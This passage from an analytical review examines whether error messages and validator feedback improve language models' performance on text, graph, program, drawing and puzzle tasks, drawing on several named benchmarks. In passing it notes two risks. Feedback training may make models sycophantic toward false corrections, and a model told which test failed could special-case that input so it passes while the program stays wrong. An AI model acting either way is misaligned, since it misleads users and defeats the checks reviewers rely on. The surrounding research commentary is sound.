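The RL²F results suggest that a low score after feedback may not mean a model lacks reasoning ability. Two versions of Gemma gave similar first answers, but their results diverged after they received hints. In RefineBench, GPT-5 wrote better first answers than Claude Opus 4.1 but repaired a smaller share of its failures. In one transcript from Klissarov and colleagues, the untrained Gemini 2.5 Flash received specific mathematical corrections and repeated its answer exactly, the second time without any visible reasoning. That failure doesn't show whether the model could have solved the problem by following the corrections.

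A high score after such training is also ambiguous, because the student may have learned to reason from hints or mainly to stop repeating rejected answers. Avoiding repeats would by itself raise the score, since the checker would see more distinct guesses. The study did not test the trained student with only a verdict, with a hint for another problem or with fresh retries. Any of these conditions would help separate the two explanations.

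Training could also make the student too compliant. Its teachers had the right solution, so accepting a correction usually helped. Klissarov and colleagues say this might encourage sycophancy, or agreeing with the user even when the user is wrong. Sending the model false corrections before and after training would show whether it had become better at judging feedback or only more willing to follow it.

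## Text, graphs and programs: what naming the failed requirement adds

In some tasks, a program can check each requirement separately. For example, a sentence must have ten words and end with a given word, or a piece of software must return the right output for each of twenty inputs. Experimenters can then vary only whether the backprompt names the failed requirement. In the earlier comparison of feedback levels, naming the error clearly helped GPT-4 in Blocksworld but not in graph colouring. Newer studies of text, graphs and programs mostly find small benefits from naming, and some of the reported gains from feedback may come from keeping the better of two attempts.

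### Counting letters and words

*COLLIE* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines a small grammar for requirements on text. Each basic requirement either constrains a count, such as the number of letters in a word, or fixes what appears at a certain position. "And" and "or" combine these into longer instructions. The dataset has 2,080 instructions of 13 kinds, with target values taken from real text so that every instruction has at least one natural answer. Because the requirements are formal, a program can determine which ones an answer breaks and turn the result into a backprompt by fixed rules.

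In July 2023, GPT-4 satisfied 50.9% of the instructions at the first attempt. With feedback, its score levelled off at 66% after three more rounds. Yao and colleagues call this comparable to five independent attempts, which would make four attempts with feedback about as good as five without it. But the paper also reports 63% for 20 independent attempts, which would put feedback clearly ahead, so the comparison is only rough.

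The gain depended on the kind of requirement. For words of at most ten letters with a given last letter, success rose from 62.1% to what is probably 100% (the paper prints "10%"). Sentences of exactly 82 characters stayed hard, as did ten-letter words with specified letters in three positions. GPT-4 reads and writes tokens rather than letters, so when told that a sentence has the wrong length, it has to repeat the same counting that went wrong the first time.

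### Graphs built to specification

*GraphInstruct* compares feedback levels more directly. Each of its 800 instructions requires a model to write out a graph as lists of nodes and edges. One specifies a connected graph of 8 nodes with exactly 3 edges at each node, which implies 12 edges in total. Others set numerical properties such as density, describe a social or citation network, or call for changes to an existing graph. The score is a weighted average between 0 and 1. Meeting the stated requirements counts most, but validity and resemblance to reference graphs also count, so a gain of 0.01 doesn't mean that one more graph in a hundred is correct.

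The feedback experiment used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, with up to three rounds.

| What the model received | Score | Gain over the row above | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries without checking | 0.749 | – | – |
| Pass/fail verdict | 0.795 | 0.046 | 75% |
| Category of the failed requirement | 0.802 | 0.008 | 12% |
| Required and observed values | 0.810 | 0.008 | 13% |

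The paper concludes that improvement depends mainly on how informative the error signal is, rather than on the amount of computation. Its results are hard to reconcile with this, since three quarters of the gain came with the least informative message.

That first step also changed how the scored graph was chosen, as well as the message. In the retry condition, the model produced three graphs and the experimenters scored the last one. This should do no better than a single attempt, and it didn't (0.749 against 0.752). In the feedback conditions, the loop kept a revision only if it met a larger share of the requirements, and stopped when all of them were met. There was no control in which the model retried from scratch and the validator chose the best graph, so the 0.046 combines the effect of selection with that of feedback.

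The published procedure allows a rough estimate of how much selection could matter. When the validator can't read an answer as a graph, the loop repeats the original prompt once, without feedback, and keeps the better result. On the instructions that combine several requirements, 45% of GPT-4o-mini's single attempts were unreadable. If the retry failed equally often, independently of the first attempt, about 20% would remain unreadable (0.45²), a drop of 25 points. These instructions make up 15% of the total score, and their average of 0.585 implies that a readable answer scores at most about 0.9 more than an unreadable one. This rule alone could add up to 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.15 ≈ 0.03, well over half of the first step. The true figure is probably lower, because some instructions are harder than others and their retries would fail more often.

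The three feedback conditions used the same procedure, so comparing them better isolates the value of naming the failure. Together, the category and the exact values added 0.015. Extra rounds added slightly more, raising the score with exact values from 0.800 after one round to 0.821 after five. But one round with exact values did about as well as three with only a verdict, so a fuller message may save rounds. All these differences are close to the noise. Runs limited to 10, 15 and 20 rounds scored 0.818, 0.827 and 0.816, although more rounds shouldn't make the result worse. Still, the paper reports the same order of the four conditions in all six groups of instructions, which makes a small real benefit plausible.

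Reasoning before the answer reduced the loop's advantage. When Qwen3.5-35B answered directly, it scored 0.800 with unchecked retries and 0.883 in the loop. With its reasoning mode on, the scores were 0.874 and 0.896. Reasoning without the loop raised the score nearly as much as the loop without reasoning, perhaps because the model found some of its errors before the validator could.

Feedback had almost no effect on scores for the instructions about social, citation and similar networks. GPT-4o-mini scored between 0.750 and 0.754 in all 24 combinations of rounds and feedback level. Its graphs already met most of the requirements the validator checked, and lost points mainly for not resembling the text of the reference graphs. Putting three example graphs in the prompt raised the score from 0.744 to 0.798.

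### Repairs that break another requirement

As in graph colouring, repairing one fault can create another. Suppose the model's version of the graph with 8 nodes and 3 edges at each has 11 edges instead of 12, because nodes P and Q, which are already joined to each other, have only two edges each. The validator reports that P, Q and the total are wrong. The model then adds an edge from P to R and another from Q to S. This corrects P and Q, but R and S now have four edges each and the total is 13.

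Three requirements failed before the revision and three fail after it, so the total doesn't show what changed. To see that, we can compare F, the set of requirements that failed before, with G, the set that fail now.

- Fixed requirements are those in F but not in G.
- Broken requirements are those in G but not in F.

The model fixed two failed requirements and broke two others, so the number of failures stayed the same. The edge total was wrong both times.

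The revision was still progress. If R and S share an edge, deleting it gives both nodes three edges, brings the total to 12 and completes the graph. The loop in *GraphInstruct* would have rejected the revision because it didn't meet a larger share of the requirements than the previous graph. This rule stops the answer from getting worse, but it also rejects revisions that could lead to a correct answer after another change.

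The risk grows with the number of requirements. Suppose a revision fixes the one failed requirement with probability q and breaks each of the other m − 1 with probability b, independently. The result is fully correct with probability

q(1 − b)ᵐ⁻¹.

With q = 0.9 and b = 0.05, that is 86% for two requirements and 63% for eight.

In *NLPG*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) report repairs and new failures separately, though for different sets of answers. They tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on IFBench, a benchmark of requests with exact rules about the form of the answer, such as which punctuation marks to use. Qwen passed the official checker on 52 of 150 requests. For 91 of the 98 failures, a system built on a language model wrote a usable diagnosis. Qwen then received the request, its own answer and the diagnosis, and had one chance to revise. It repaired 8 of the 91, or 8.8%.

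The "strict" and "loose" columns in the results table are two versions of the official checker applied to the same answers, not two experimental conditions. The table compares answers before and after revision. No condition asked for a revision without a diagnosis, so the eight repairs show the effect of the whole procedure, and how much the diagnosis added is unknown.

The overall pass rate rose from 52 to 59 of 143 answers. For the 52 answers that had already passed, the revision prompt contained no diagnosis, only an instruction to preserve what was right. One of them failed after revision, but this is little evidence about the side effects of naming a failure. An ordinary validator loop would have accepted all 52 without revision and finished with 60.

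Liu and colleagues also tried adding the official names of the failed requirements and a request to check each one. This version repaired 7 of the 91. In an audit, about 78% of the diagnoses already identified a requirement that had failed, so the names often repeated information the model had. More explicit naming didn't help this model in the test, but the first diagnosis may still have been useful.

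Their explanation is that the model struggles to satisfy several requirements at once, but the totals suggest a more basic difficulty. The 91 failed answers broke 97 requirements in total, so at least 85 broke exactly one. Revision reduced the total to 89, and the eight successful repairs could account for the whole decrease. The other 83 answers showed almost no net improvement, even though most had only one fault to correct. A list of the requirements each revision fixed and broke would show whether Qwen left those faults in place or replaced them with others.

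### When nearly every failure has the same name

Naming the failed requirement also adds little if the same one nearly always fails. De Curtò and de Zarzà (2026), in *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models*, had models help design formulas for solving differential equations numerically. These formulas replace derivatives with weighted sums over grid points and must satisfy several conditions at once, including conservation laws and accuracy near the boundary. The language model proposed only the structure of a formula, such as how many points each row near the boundary uses. A conventional program then calculated the weights, and a separate verifier tested the result.

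After a failed proposal, the model was offered, at random, a chance to refine it with a diagnosis. The verifier accepted 20 of 42 refined proposals (48%) and 25 of 55 fresh ones (45%). The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 18 points in favour of fresh proposals to 22 points in favour of refinement. The result gives no sign of a benefit from refinement, but the sample is too small to rule out a useful one. Some of the models presumably also still had access to a record of earlier work, so their fresh proposals were not strictly fresh retries.

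The causes of the failures may explain why the diagnosis did so little. For 638 proposals, the program found that no valid weights existed and could identify the cause. In 637 of them, the cause was the same compatibility condition, which links all parts of the formula. Naming this condition gives the model hardly more information than a bare rejection, and a small local change is unlikely to satisfy the condition.

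Records of earlier results may have been more useful than diagnoses. The verifier accepted 16.7% of proposals when the model had no archive of past designs, 26.7% when the archive contained only their structures, and 55.0% when it also included their full test results. An archive can show which designs worked, whereas a diagnosis explains only why one didn't. But de Curtò and de Zarzà caution that the comparison doesn't fully isolate the archive's effect, because they generated the schedule of models and roles separately for each condition. A search guided by expert knowledge, without a language model, reached 50.0%.

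### Failing tests as broken requirements

Software tests fit the same scheme. Each test is a requirement, and a report with the input, expected output and actual output corresponds to the fullest feedback level in *GraphInstruct*. But tests cover only some inputs, so a model told which test failed can pass it without fixing the program. For example, if a model learns that its sorting program fails on one list, it can add a special case for that list, leaving errors on other lists that only hidden tests would reveal.

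The earlier comparisons on programs give little sign that naming the failed test helps. Olausson and colleagues found that repair by GPT-4 did about as well as drawing independent samples, and Verma's small models did no better with real test output than when told only that the program had failed. Neither result settles whether naming the failed test helps current frontier models. When the program is a plan carried out step by step, the system can also resume after the error, so any gain may come from the saved progress as well as from naming the fault.

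### Validators that are sometimes wrong

It can be impossible to write adequate tests for programs that draw pictures. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (Reux, Acher and colleagues, 2026) studied edits to drawings in TikZ, a language for diagrams in scientific documents. A typical instruction might be to remove the teeth from a drawing of a shark. It is hard to tell from the code which curve draws which part. Given only the code for one shark, GPT-4 identified the drawing as an abstract landscape and Gemini 3 identified it as a seagull.

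The test had 100 edits, each run three times with up to five rounds per run. In most conditions, the validator was a model that can read images, and it returned a score and written advice. The loop stopped when the score was perfect. Eight people rated the drawings, and their agreement was high. The table covers validators that saw only the images.

| Validator | Model editing the code | Accepted drawings that were right | Right drawings that the validator accepted |
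|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | 76% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-VL-30B | 67% | 92% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Qwen3-VL-30B | 32% | 78% |

When Qwen checked its own work, about two thirds of the drawings it accepted were wrong, and each wrong acceptance ended the loop early. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of being right and the validator accepts every right drawing. A loop of up to five attempts then ends on a right drawing 67% of the time if the validator never accepts a wrong one, but only 43% of the time if it accepts 30% of the wrong ones.

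Two more validators help to separate judging from guiding. One always returned the same sentence, telling the model that the edit had not been applied and asking it to apply it. The other returned only a score for how closely the drawing resembled those that people had rated as perfect.

Qwen began with 20 to 24 perfect drawings out of 100. It reached 33 to 36 with informative advice from Gemini, but only 28 to 30 with the fixed sentence or the score. Describing the fault to this weaker model thus produced a few more perfect drawings than just telling it to try again. The score was accurate, but it didn't guide the model as well as a description did.

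Gemini, by contrast, began with about 75 perfect drawings and gained only a few from written advice, but reached 85 with the score alone. It could often find the right edit by itself, as long as the loop stopped once it had. The fixed sentence made its results worse, which is unsurprising because that sentence was false for about three quarters of its first drawings. A practical validator would probably achieve less than 85, because the score relied on examples of correct answers.

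Reux and colleagues also read 138 steps from these loops to see why accurate advice often failed. Some messages were vague, and others named a fault without saying what to change, left out part of the problem, or criticized the drawing without regard to the instruction. Qwen in particular often made changes with no visible effect, such as adding comments to the code. The messages that led to perfect drawings had most or all of the qualities the others lacked, including directions for the correction. Such directions are more like the hint in the colouring example than a named error, so the validator supplied part of those repairs.

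## The 8-puzzle: three levels of feedback and a list of legal moves

*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) tested models on the 8-puzzle, a small sliding-tile puzzle, and let them retry from a checkpoint with or without error messages. The best score rose from 30% to 68%, but besides error messages, the retries gave the models saved progress, more computing time and a hint. In a second experiment, the models chose one move at a time from a list of legal moves and solved no puzzles. Schepanowski and Ling attribute this failure to weak planning, but the models also had almost no memory of earlier moves.

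### Tracking the board and choosing moves

The 8-puzzle has eight numbered tiles and one gap in a three-by-three frame. A move slides a neighbouring tile into the gap, and the goal is to put the tiles in order with the gap at the bottom right. Each of the 181,440 solvable boards can be solved in 31 moves or fewer.

To write a legal plan, a model must track the positions of the gap and the tiles after every move. To reach the goal, it must also choose useful moves. An illegal move suggests a tracking error, while a legal plan that returns to an earlier board or stops short of the goal suggests a poor choice of moves. These two kinds of error aren't fully separate, because choosing useful moves also requires tracking how they would change the board.

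Schepanowski and Ling used 50 random boards, ten from each of five difficulty bands. They tested GPT-5-Thinking, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, with limits of 30 minutes and 64,000 tokens per reply. They didn't let the models run code, because a short search program can solve any 8-puzzle.

One prompt gave only the rules. Another added three worked examples that showed the board after every move. The last, the search prompt, solved the same examples by a search guided by Manhattan distance, which is the total number of steps between the tiles and their places. In all three examples, every move of the solution reduces this distance. Harder boards often lack such a route. One run in the study reached this board:

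| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | gap | 3 |
| 7 | 8 | 5 |

Only three tiles are out of place and the Manhattan distance is 4, but the shortest solution has 16 moves. All four legal moves increase the distance, so a solver has to make the board look worse before it can solve it.

### What each retry contained

After a failed first attempt, the model had up to three more under each of three conditions.

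- Repeat: the current board, presented as a new puzzle with no feedback.
- Specific feedback: the board and the reason for the failure, such as the number of the tile that could not move.
- Suggestive feedback: the same message and the length of the shortest solution from that board.

In all three conditions, the model restarted from the checkpoint. After an illegal move or a repeated board, it resumed from just before the mistake, and after a plan that stopped early, it resumed from where the plan ended. If it had run out of time or given no moves, there was no progress to save.

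In the paper's main example, the model's first plan had 18 moves. The first seven were legal, but the eighth was illegal because it slid tile 1, which was diagonal to the gap.

| Starting board | Board before the error | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 6 2 1 | 5 6 1 | 1 2 3 |
| gap 7 3 | 2 gap 3 | 4 5 6 |
| 5 4 8 | 4 7 8 | 7 8 gap |

The backprompt contained the second board, the message that move 1 was invalid and a hint that the shortest solution had 12 moves. The model replied with 6, 1, 3, 6, 2, 5, 1, 2, 5, 4, 7, 8, which solved the puzzle. The 11 moves after the opening 6 are the same ones that remained in the first plan, so the original mistake was a single missing move.

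It is hard to say which part of the backprompt helped. On the retry, the model had to find the remaining moves, at least 12, instead of a whole solution, and the new board already showed that tile 1 was not next to the gap. The hint could also have helped, because if the model produced the same 11 moves again, it could use the number 12 to detect that its plan was too short.

### Scores and costs

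The table gives each model's best result before and after the retries. The costs are averages over the puzzles each model solved in its best condition.

| Model | Best single attempt | Best after retries | Best condition | Minutes | Tokens | Moves (shortest possible) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 30% | 68% | Search prompt, error and hint | 23.9 | 75,284 | 48.9 (21.0) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2% | 18% | Rules only, no feedback | 6.7 | 58,651 | 30.6 (19.7) |
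| GPT-5-mini | 8% | 18% | Worked examples, no feedback | 9.9 | 44,272 | 28.4 (19.1) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | – | – | – | – |

GPT-5-Thinking solved 15 puzzles at first and 19 of the other 35 later, a repair rate of 54%. With the search prompt and with the rules alone, its score rose as feedback became more detailed, which suggests that the messages or the hint helped. With the worked examples, both its score and GPT-5-mini's fell as feedback became more detailed. Gemini matched its 18% with the search prompt and suggestive feedback, but did not exceed it.

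Each puzzle is worth two percentage points, so small differences between conditions mean little. The 95% interval for GPT-5-Thinking's 68% is about 54 to 79%, which is slightly too high because 68% is the best score from nine combinations of prompt and retry condition. Both GPT-5 models scored lower with the worked examples, but the study did not test why.

The loop also gave the models more time. GPT-5-Thinking had 30 minutes for a single attempt and up to two hours for four attempts. In one published run, its first call timed out without an answer. A model that fails this way may need more time rather than a description of its error.

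### Saved progress as a separate advantage

The repeat condition is a good control for the error messages, because the other two conditions also save progress and allow the same number of attempts. But its retries continue from the saved progress instead of starting over, so the study can't separate the benefit of another attempt from the benefit of a shorter puzzle.

A simple model shows how large that second benefit could be. Suppose a solution needs d moves, the model gets each one right with probability q, and an attempt ends at the first error. A single attempt succeeds with probability qᵈ. If every retry resumes just before the error, four attempts succeed as long as the model makes no more than three errors in total. The probability of this is

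qᵈ [1 + d(1 − q) + d(d + 1)(1 − q)²/2 + d(d + 1)(d + 2)(1 − q)³/6].

With q = 0.9 and d = 22, the model succeeds 10% of the time with one attempt, 34% with four attempts that each start from scratch, and 76% with four attempts that keep saved progress. Its skill is the same in all three cases, and it never receives an error message.

Gemini's results are consistent with such an effect. It solved one of the 50 puzzles at first and nine (18%) after repeats without feedback. If its chance of success was 2% per attempt, four independent attempts from the original boards would solve no more than about 8% of the puzzles. But one success in 50 is also compatible with a true rate of around 10%, at which four attempts could solve up to 34%. Only independent retries from the original boards would show whether the effect is real.

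In real puzzles, the saved board isn't always closer to the goal. GPT-5-mini once made 13 legal moves before an error, then began its next attempt by reversing the last five. It solved the puzzle on the attempt after that. The program cleared its record of visited boards before each attempt, so it did not count the reversal as a loop. Retries therefore also let the model undo a bad sequence of moves, which it could not do within a single attempt. Later experiments on restarting plans separate the effect of the board state from that of the error message.

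### How the hint helps with the solving

The error message in the specific condition reports a broken rule, whereas finding the length of the shortest solution requires the program to solve the puzzle. Schepanowski and Ling computed this length with IDA*, a standard search algorithm, and withheld the solution's moves.

The number still helps with the search. A solver that knows the shortest solution has 16 moves can ignore shorter plans and judge roughly when to abandon a long one. The hint also shows that the board above, with three misplaced tiles, is further from solved than it looks. GPT-5-Thinking received the 16-move hint on its last attempt at the puzzle, after hints of 22 and 21 moves on the previous two attempts, and ran out of time.

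If the program gave the distance after every possible move, a model could solve any board by always choosing the move with the lowest number. A single number per attempt reveals much less, but the validator still does some of the solving, as with the hint in the colouring example. The 68% score therefore reflects both GPT-5-Thinking's ability and a solver's estimate of the work remaining. Testing the model with the hint but no error message, or with a false length, would show how much the hint mattered.

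### Choosing from a list of legal moves

In the second experiment, a program tracked the board. On each call, it gave the model the current board, the legal moves and the previous move, and asked which legal move made the most progress. The program made that move and called the model again, up to 50 times. No model solved any of the puzzles.

GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier board in every run, Gemini in 92% of runs and Llama in 86%. GPT-5-mini reached the 50-move limit in 68% of its runs. On average, it made nearly 47 legal moves but reduced the Manhattan distance by only about six. Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models plan poorly even when they don't have to track the board.

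This conclusion has some support. A solver that found a shortest solution on every call would need no memory, because each move would bring it one step closer to the goal. Llama also broke an explicit instruction in its published run. It slid tile 1, was told that this was its previous move, and slid it straight back. GPT-5-mini often went 50 moves without repeating a board, so loops don't explain its failure in those runs.

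But the design makes loops likely for any solver that falls short of this standard. Each choice depends only on the current board and the previous move, so a solver that always responds to the same input in the same way will loop once the same board and previous move recur together. The models ran at temperature 1, so they could have chosen differently on a repeated board, but a run ended as soon as a board appeared twice.

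The prompt only forbade undoing the previous move. The shortest loop without an immediate reversal takes 12 moves and moves the gap around the same two-by-two block three times. A model that sees only the previous move can't recognise such a loop. The published failure categories don't distinguish this kind of loop from Llama's immediate reversal, so they don't show how many models failed to use information they had and how many lacked it.

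The rule also made mistakes harder to correct. *PACE* (2026), a study of when models should commit to actions, notes that every slide in these puzzles is reversible, so an error normally only wastes moves. Here, undoing a bad move counted as a loop and ended the run, so a model could recover only by finding a different route.

The format may also have discouraged planning. The prompt suggested using any heuristic to pick the next move, and only that move carried over to the next call. A model could find a good ten-move plan, make the first move and then have to find the plan again. If it found a different plan the next time, the two could work against each other. GPT-5-Thinking had solved four puzzles (8%) in one reply with only the rules, so it could sometimes find a complete plan. The drop from four to zero is too small to show that the new format did harm, but it is no evidence that the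 legal moves helped.

### What a fairer test would supply

Conventional search programs can solve the puzzle one move at a time, but they keep a memory. Korf's *Real-Time Heuristic Search* (1988) describes a program that stores a revised estimate of the distance to the goal whenever it leaves a board. Each trip around a loop raises the lowest estimate among the loop's boards, until a route out looks better. Korf proved that this method always finds a solution in a finite puzzle whose goal can be reached from every board.

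His program looked ten moves ahead and still needed an average of 42 moves to solve the 8-puzzle, twice the average length of the shortest solution. Even with perfect tracking and memory, it would have come close to the 50-move limit, and returning to an earlier board would have ended its run much sooner.

A fairer version of the legal-move test would therefore show the model all the boards it has visited, allow it to return to them and raise the limit. It would also let the model carry a written plan from call to call and make several moves at once. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) already uses part of this design for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs. It gives the model the full history of moves at every step and blocks illegal ones. Running a random chooser and a simple search program under the same conditions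 would show how much skill the test requires.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that isolated calls can fail even when the prompt explains how to solve the puzzle. They used Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of n pieces swap places. OpenAI's o4-mini was reliable on most moves but consistently wrong on a few. With one isolated call per move, it could not get past n = 11. When it looked up to eight moves ahead and the system combined overlapping predictions, it solved 76% of runs at n = 13. Both setups supplied the same strategy, so the failures at n = 13 can't show that the model lacked a plan.

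Isolated calls work better when every step is easy. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed a Tower of Hanoi task of over a million moves. Pushkin and Abbé report that it used isolated calls in much the same way, with voting to remove occasional errors. Looking ahead helps a solver more in the 8-puzzle, which has no rule for finding a shortest solution as simple as Tower of Hanoi's rule for the next move.

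### Sliding puzzles in late 2026

The scores from 2025 no longer describe the best models. In *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, Cheng and Ling (2026) tested seven models on four-by-four boards, some with blocked squares. The models had one reply per attempt, with no tools or feedback. The main set had 320 boards with shortest solutions of 10, 20, 30 or 40 moves, and each model tried every board three times.

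OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 solved every board on all three attempts. The other four models completed 56 to 84% of their plans. Most of their failures were legal plans that didn't reach the goal, so tracking the board was no longer this group's main weakness. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, wrote 142 such plans and only 16 with an illegal move.

These boards are larger than those in the 8-puzzle study but easier in one respect. Cheng and Ling used only boards that can be solved with every move reducing the tiles' total distance from their places, so that they would know the length of the shortest solution without a full search. This excludes boards like the one with three misplaced tiles and a 16-move solution. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, completed 56% of its plans on the larger boards, which suggests that the selection matters. The scores are therefore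 not an exact measure of progress since the earlier study.

The best models' tracking is nevertheless far better than in the 2025 results. On a separate set with shortest solutions of 50 or 60 moves, all of Astra's plans were legal and reached the goal, although they averaged around 126 moves, about 71 more than necessary. A validator that checks only legality and the final board would have nothing to correct in them. One that also reported wasted moves could still help, since only 27% of Astra's plans on the main set were as short as possible.

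## Pencil puzzles: one answer compared with moves checked along the way

In *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, Waugh (2026) tested 51 language models on logic puzzles such as Sudoku, nearly all of them in two modes. In the first, the model wrote its whole solution in a single reply. In the second, it could make moves, check the board for broken rules and start again any number of times. On the same 84 puzzles, GPT-5.2 at its highest effort setting solved 20.2% in the first mode and 56.0% in the second. But the second mode provided much more than error messages, and Waugh didn't test its parts separately. Many runs also ended in timeouts, which makes the gains hard to compare between models.

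### A puzzle and an error message

The puzzles come from puzz.link, a Japanese community whose members make and share them. Waugh collected 62,231 puzzles of 94 kinds and confirmed with a solver that each has exactly one solution. The benchmark uses 300 of them, 15 from each of 20 kinds, with equal numbers of short, medium and long solutions. The median grid has 100 cells.

In norinori, one of the 20 kinds, the solver shades cells. Every outlined region must contain exactly two shaded cells, and every shaded cell must share a side with exactly one other shaded cell. The shaded cells therefore form separate dominoes, which may cross the borders between regions. Here is a made-up puzzle with 12 cells and three regions (A, B and C), followed by an illegal position and the solution.

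| Regions | Illegal position | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| A A B B | ■ ■ · ■ | ■ ■ · · |
| B B B C | · · · · | · · · ■ |
| B B B C | · · · · | ■ ■ · ■ |

In the illegal position, the validator marks the top right cell and reports "Shaded cell has no adjacent shaded cell". The right repair is to clear the corner, because shading either neighbour would fail. Shading the cell to the left would join the corner to the domino in region A. Shading the cell below would lead to a line of three, because that cell belongs to region C, where both cells must be shaded.

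The validator checks the board against the rules, not the solution. A solver that correctly shades the bottom left cell first would get the same message until it shaded the domino's second cell, so the message can indicate an unfinished domino as well as a mistake. The validator also doesn't flag a wrong move that hasn't yet broken a rule.

### One reply or many turns

In both modes, the prompt contains the rules, the board as text and a solved example. In the single-reply mode, the model answers with a complete list of mouse actions, such as "mouse,left,3,5" for a left click at column 3, row 5.

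In the interactive mode, which Waugh calls agentic, the model has tools to make one or more moves, check the board, read the rules, reset the puzzle and give up. The program returns the board after every move, but reports which rules are broken only if the model asks for a check. If the model stops too early, the program tells it that the puzzle isn't complete and that it should keep going. The limit is 5,000 moves.

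The 1,602 interactive runs had a median length of 29 turns and 17 minutes. The longest runs reached 1,221 turns and 14.3 hours. Approximate Labs' release announcement, *Pencil Puzzle Benchmark* (2026), links to a replay in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved a puzzle after 214 tool calls and 62 resets, so a single interactive run can include dozens of fresh starts.

### The same puzzles in both modes

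The main table compares single replies on all 300 puzzles with interactive runs on far fewer. Most models had interactive runs on 30 puzzles of only four kinds, and the three strongest had them on 84. Of those 84, 36 belonged to the same four kinds, which make up only a fifth of the full benchmark. The difference between the two columns therefore reflects both the change of mode and the change of puzzles. Waugh also gives results on matched puzzles for the models below. Extended thinking lets Claude write a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

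| Model | Headline scores | Single reply, same puzzles | Interactive, same puzzles | Matched gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, highest effort | 27.0% → 56.0% | 17 of 84 (20.2%) | 47 of 84 (56.0%) | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 27.3% → 33.3% | 24 of 84 (28.6%) | 28 of 84 (33.3%) | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended thinking | 0.3% → 30.0% | 0 of 30 | 9 of 30 (30.0%) | 30.0 |

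The headline scores understate GPT-5.2's gain by almost seven points and slightly overstate the gain for Claude with extended thinking. Each model tried each puzzle once per mode. GPT-5.2's net gain of 30 puzzles is too large to be due to chance, but Claude's net gain of four with extended thinking could easily be.

Waugh reports that 49% of the 300 puzzles were not solved by any model in either mode. But at least 216 of the 300 were never run interactively. Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau (2026) found in *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* that seven of the strongest models were run interactively on only 9.6% of the benchmark puzzles they had failed in a single reply. The unsolved share is therefore partly a result of how few puzzles the models tried interactively.

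### Runs that never finished

Waugh counts a puzzle as unsolved if the run ended in a timeout or another technical error. These errors were common and affected the two modes unequally.

| Model and mode | Solved | Wrong or gave up | Technical error | Solved, as a share of finished runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, highest effort, single reply | 81 | 87 | 132 | 48% |
| The same, interactive | 47 | 8 | 29 | 85% |
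| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking, single reply | 82 | 207 | 11 | 28% |
| The same, interactive | 28 | 23 | 33 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended thinking, single reply | 1 | 299 | 0 | 0.3% |
| The same, interactive | 9 | 1 | 20 | 90% |

The last column shows how much is uncertain, but it isn't a corrected score, because runs on hard puzzles probably take longer and so fail more often. With extended thinking, Claude lost 39% of its interactive runs to errors but under 4% of its single replies, so its gain of 4.8 points may greatly understate how much the tools helped. The contrast with GPT-5.2's gain is therefore weak evidence that one model uses feedback better than the other.

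GPT-5.2's error rate for single replies is 44% according to the counts, although the paper's text puts it at 35%. All the failures came after one to four hours, mostly two to three, which suggests a time limit on the provider's servers. The interactive mode may have helped simply by splitting one very long calculation into shorter requests.

Most of Claude's 20 interrupted runs without extended thinking would probably have failed even if they had finished. A version of the same model with a million-token context window finished all 30 interactive runs and solved 11 puzzles, only two more than the version with interrupted runs.

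### What the interactive mode adds

The interactive mode differs from a single reply in at least five ways, and each would need its own control.

| Advantage | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Error messages | The same tools, with a check that reports only whether the puzzle is solved |
| An up-to-date board | The same tools, without showing the board after each move |
| More attempts | Fresh single replies until the validator accepts one |
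| More computation | One reply with the token budget of a whole session |
| Practice with the move format | One reply that gives the finished grid instead of a list of clicks |

Waugh ran none of these. The last advantage helps a model that has worked out the solution but miscounts the columns. In a single reply, that model fails, but with the tools it sees the wrong cell change and can adjust. The prompt includes a warning to study how the coordinates work.

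The published costs allow a rough check on the number of attempts. A GPT-5.2 session cost $9.74 on average and a single reply $3.76, so three fresh retries would have cost slightly more than a session. If every puzzle had a 20.2% chance of success per attempt, three attempts would solve

1 − 0.798³ = 0.49,

or 49% of the puzzles, and fewer if the puzzles differ in difficulty. This is below the 56% that GPT-5.2 reached with the tools, which suggests that they did more than pay for extra attempts. But the recorded costs omit tokens from sessions that ended in errors, about a third of the total. If a session really cost as much as four replies, the limit rises to about 60% and the comparison settles nothing.

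For Claude without extended thinking, the same calculation can't rule out retries as the explanation. A session cost $10.89, as much as about 218 single replies at five cents each. At a success rate of one in 300, that many retries could solve up to 52% of the puzzles. Running the retries would have been a cheap way to check, though the true figure would probably be far lower, since most of the puzzles may have been too hard for it to solve in a single reply.

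Sghaier and colleagues did separate the effect of more attempts from that of more computation, though for a very different kind of model. They trained a network with seven million parameters, tiny by the standards of language models, to refine a whole grid in repeated steps. On 49 small benchmark puzzles of five kinds, one run of 16 steps solved 62.6%. Letting it run a hundred times longer raised this to 69.4%. A hundred runs of the original length, each with some random noise, used the same amount of computation and reached 89.8%, with the network itself selecting which answer to submit. It received no error messages. Long runs tended to stay stuck near the same wrong answer, and the noise sometimes got them out. Language models may behave differently, but resets could help them in a similar way.

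The strongest sign that the interactive mode helps comes from heyawake, sashigane and shakashaka puzzles. None of the 51 models solved any of these in a single reply, but GPT-5.2 solved five of them with the tools. This doesn't show which of the interactive mode's advantages mattered.

### Reasoning effort and iteration

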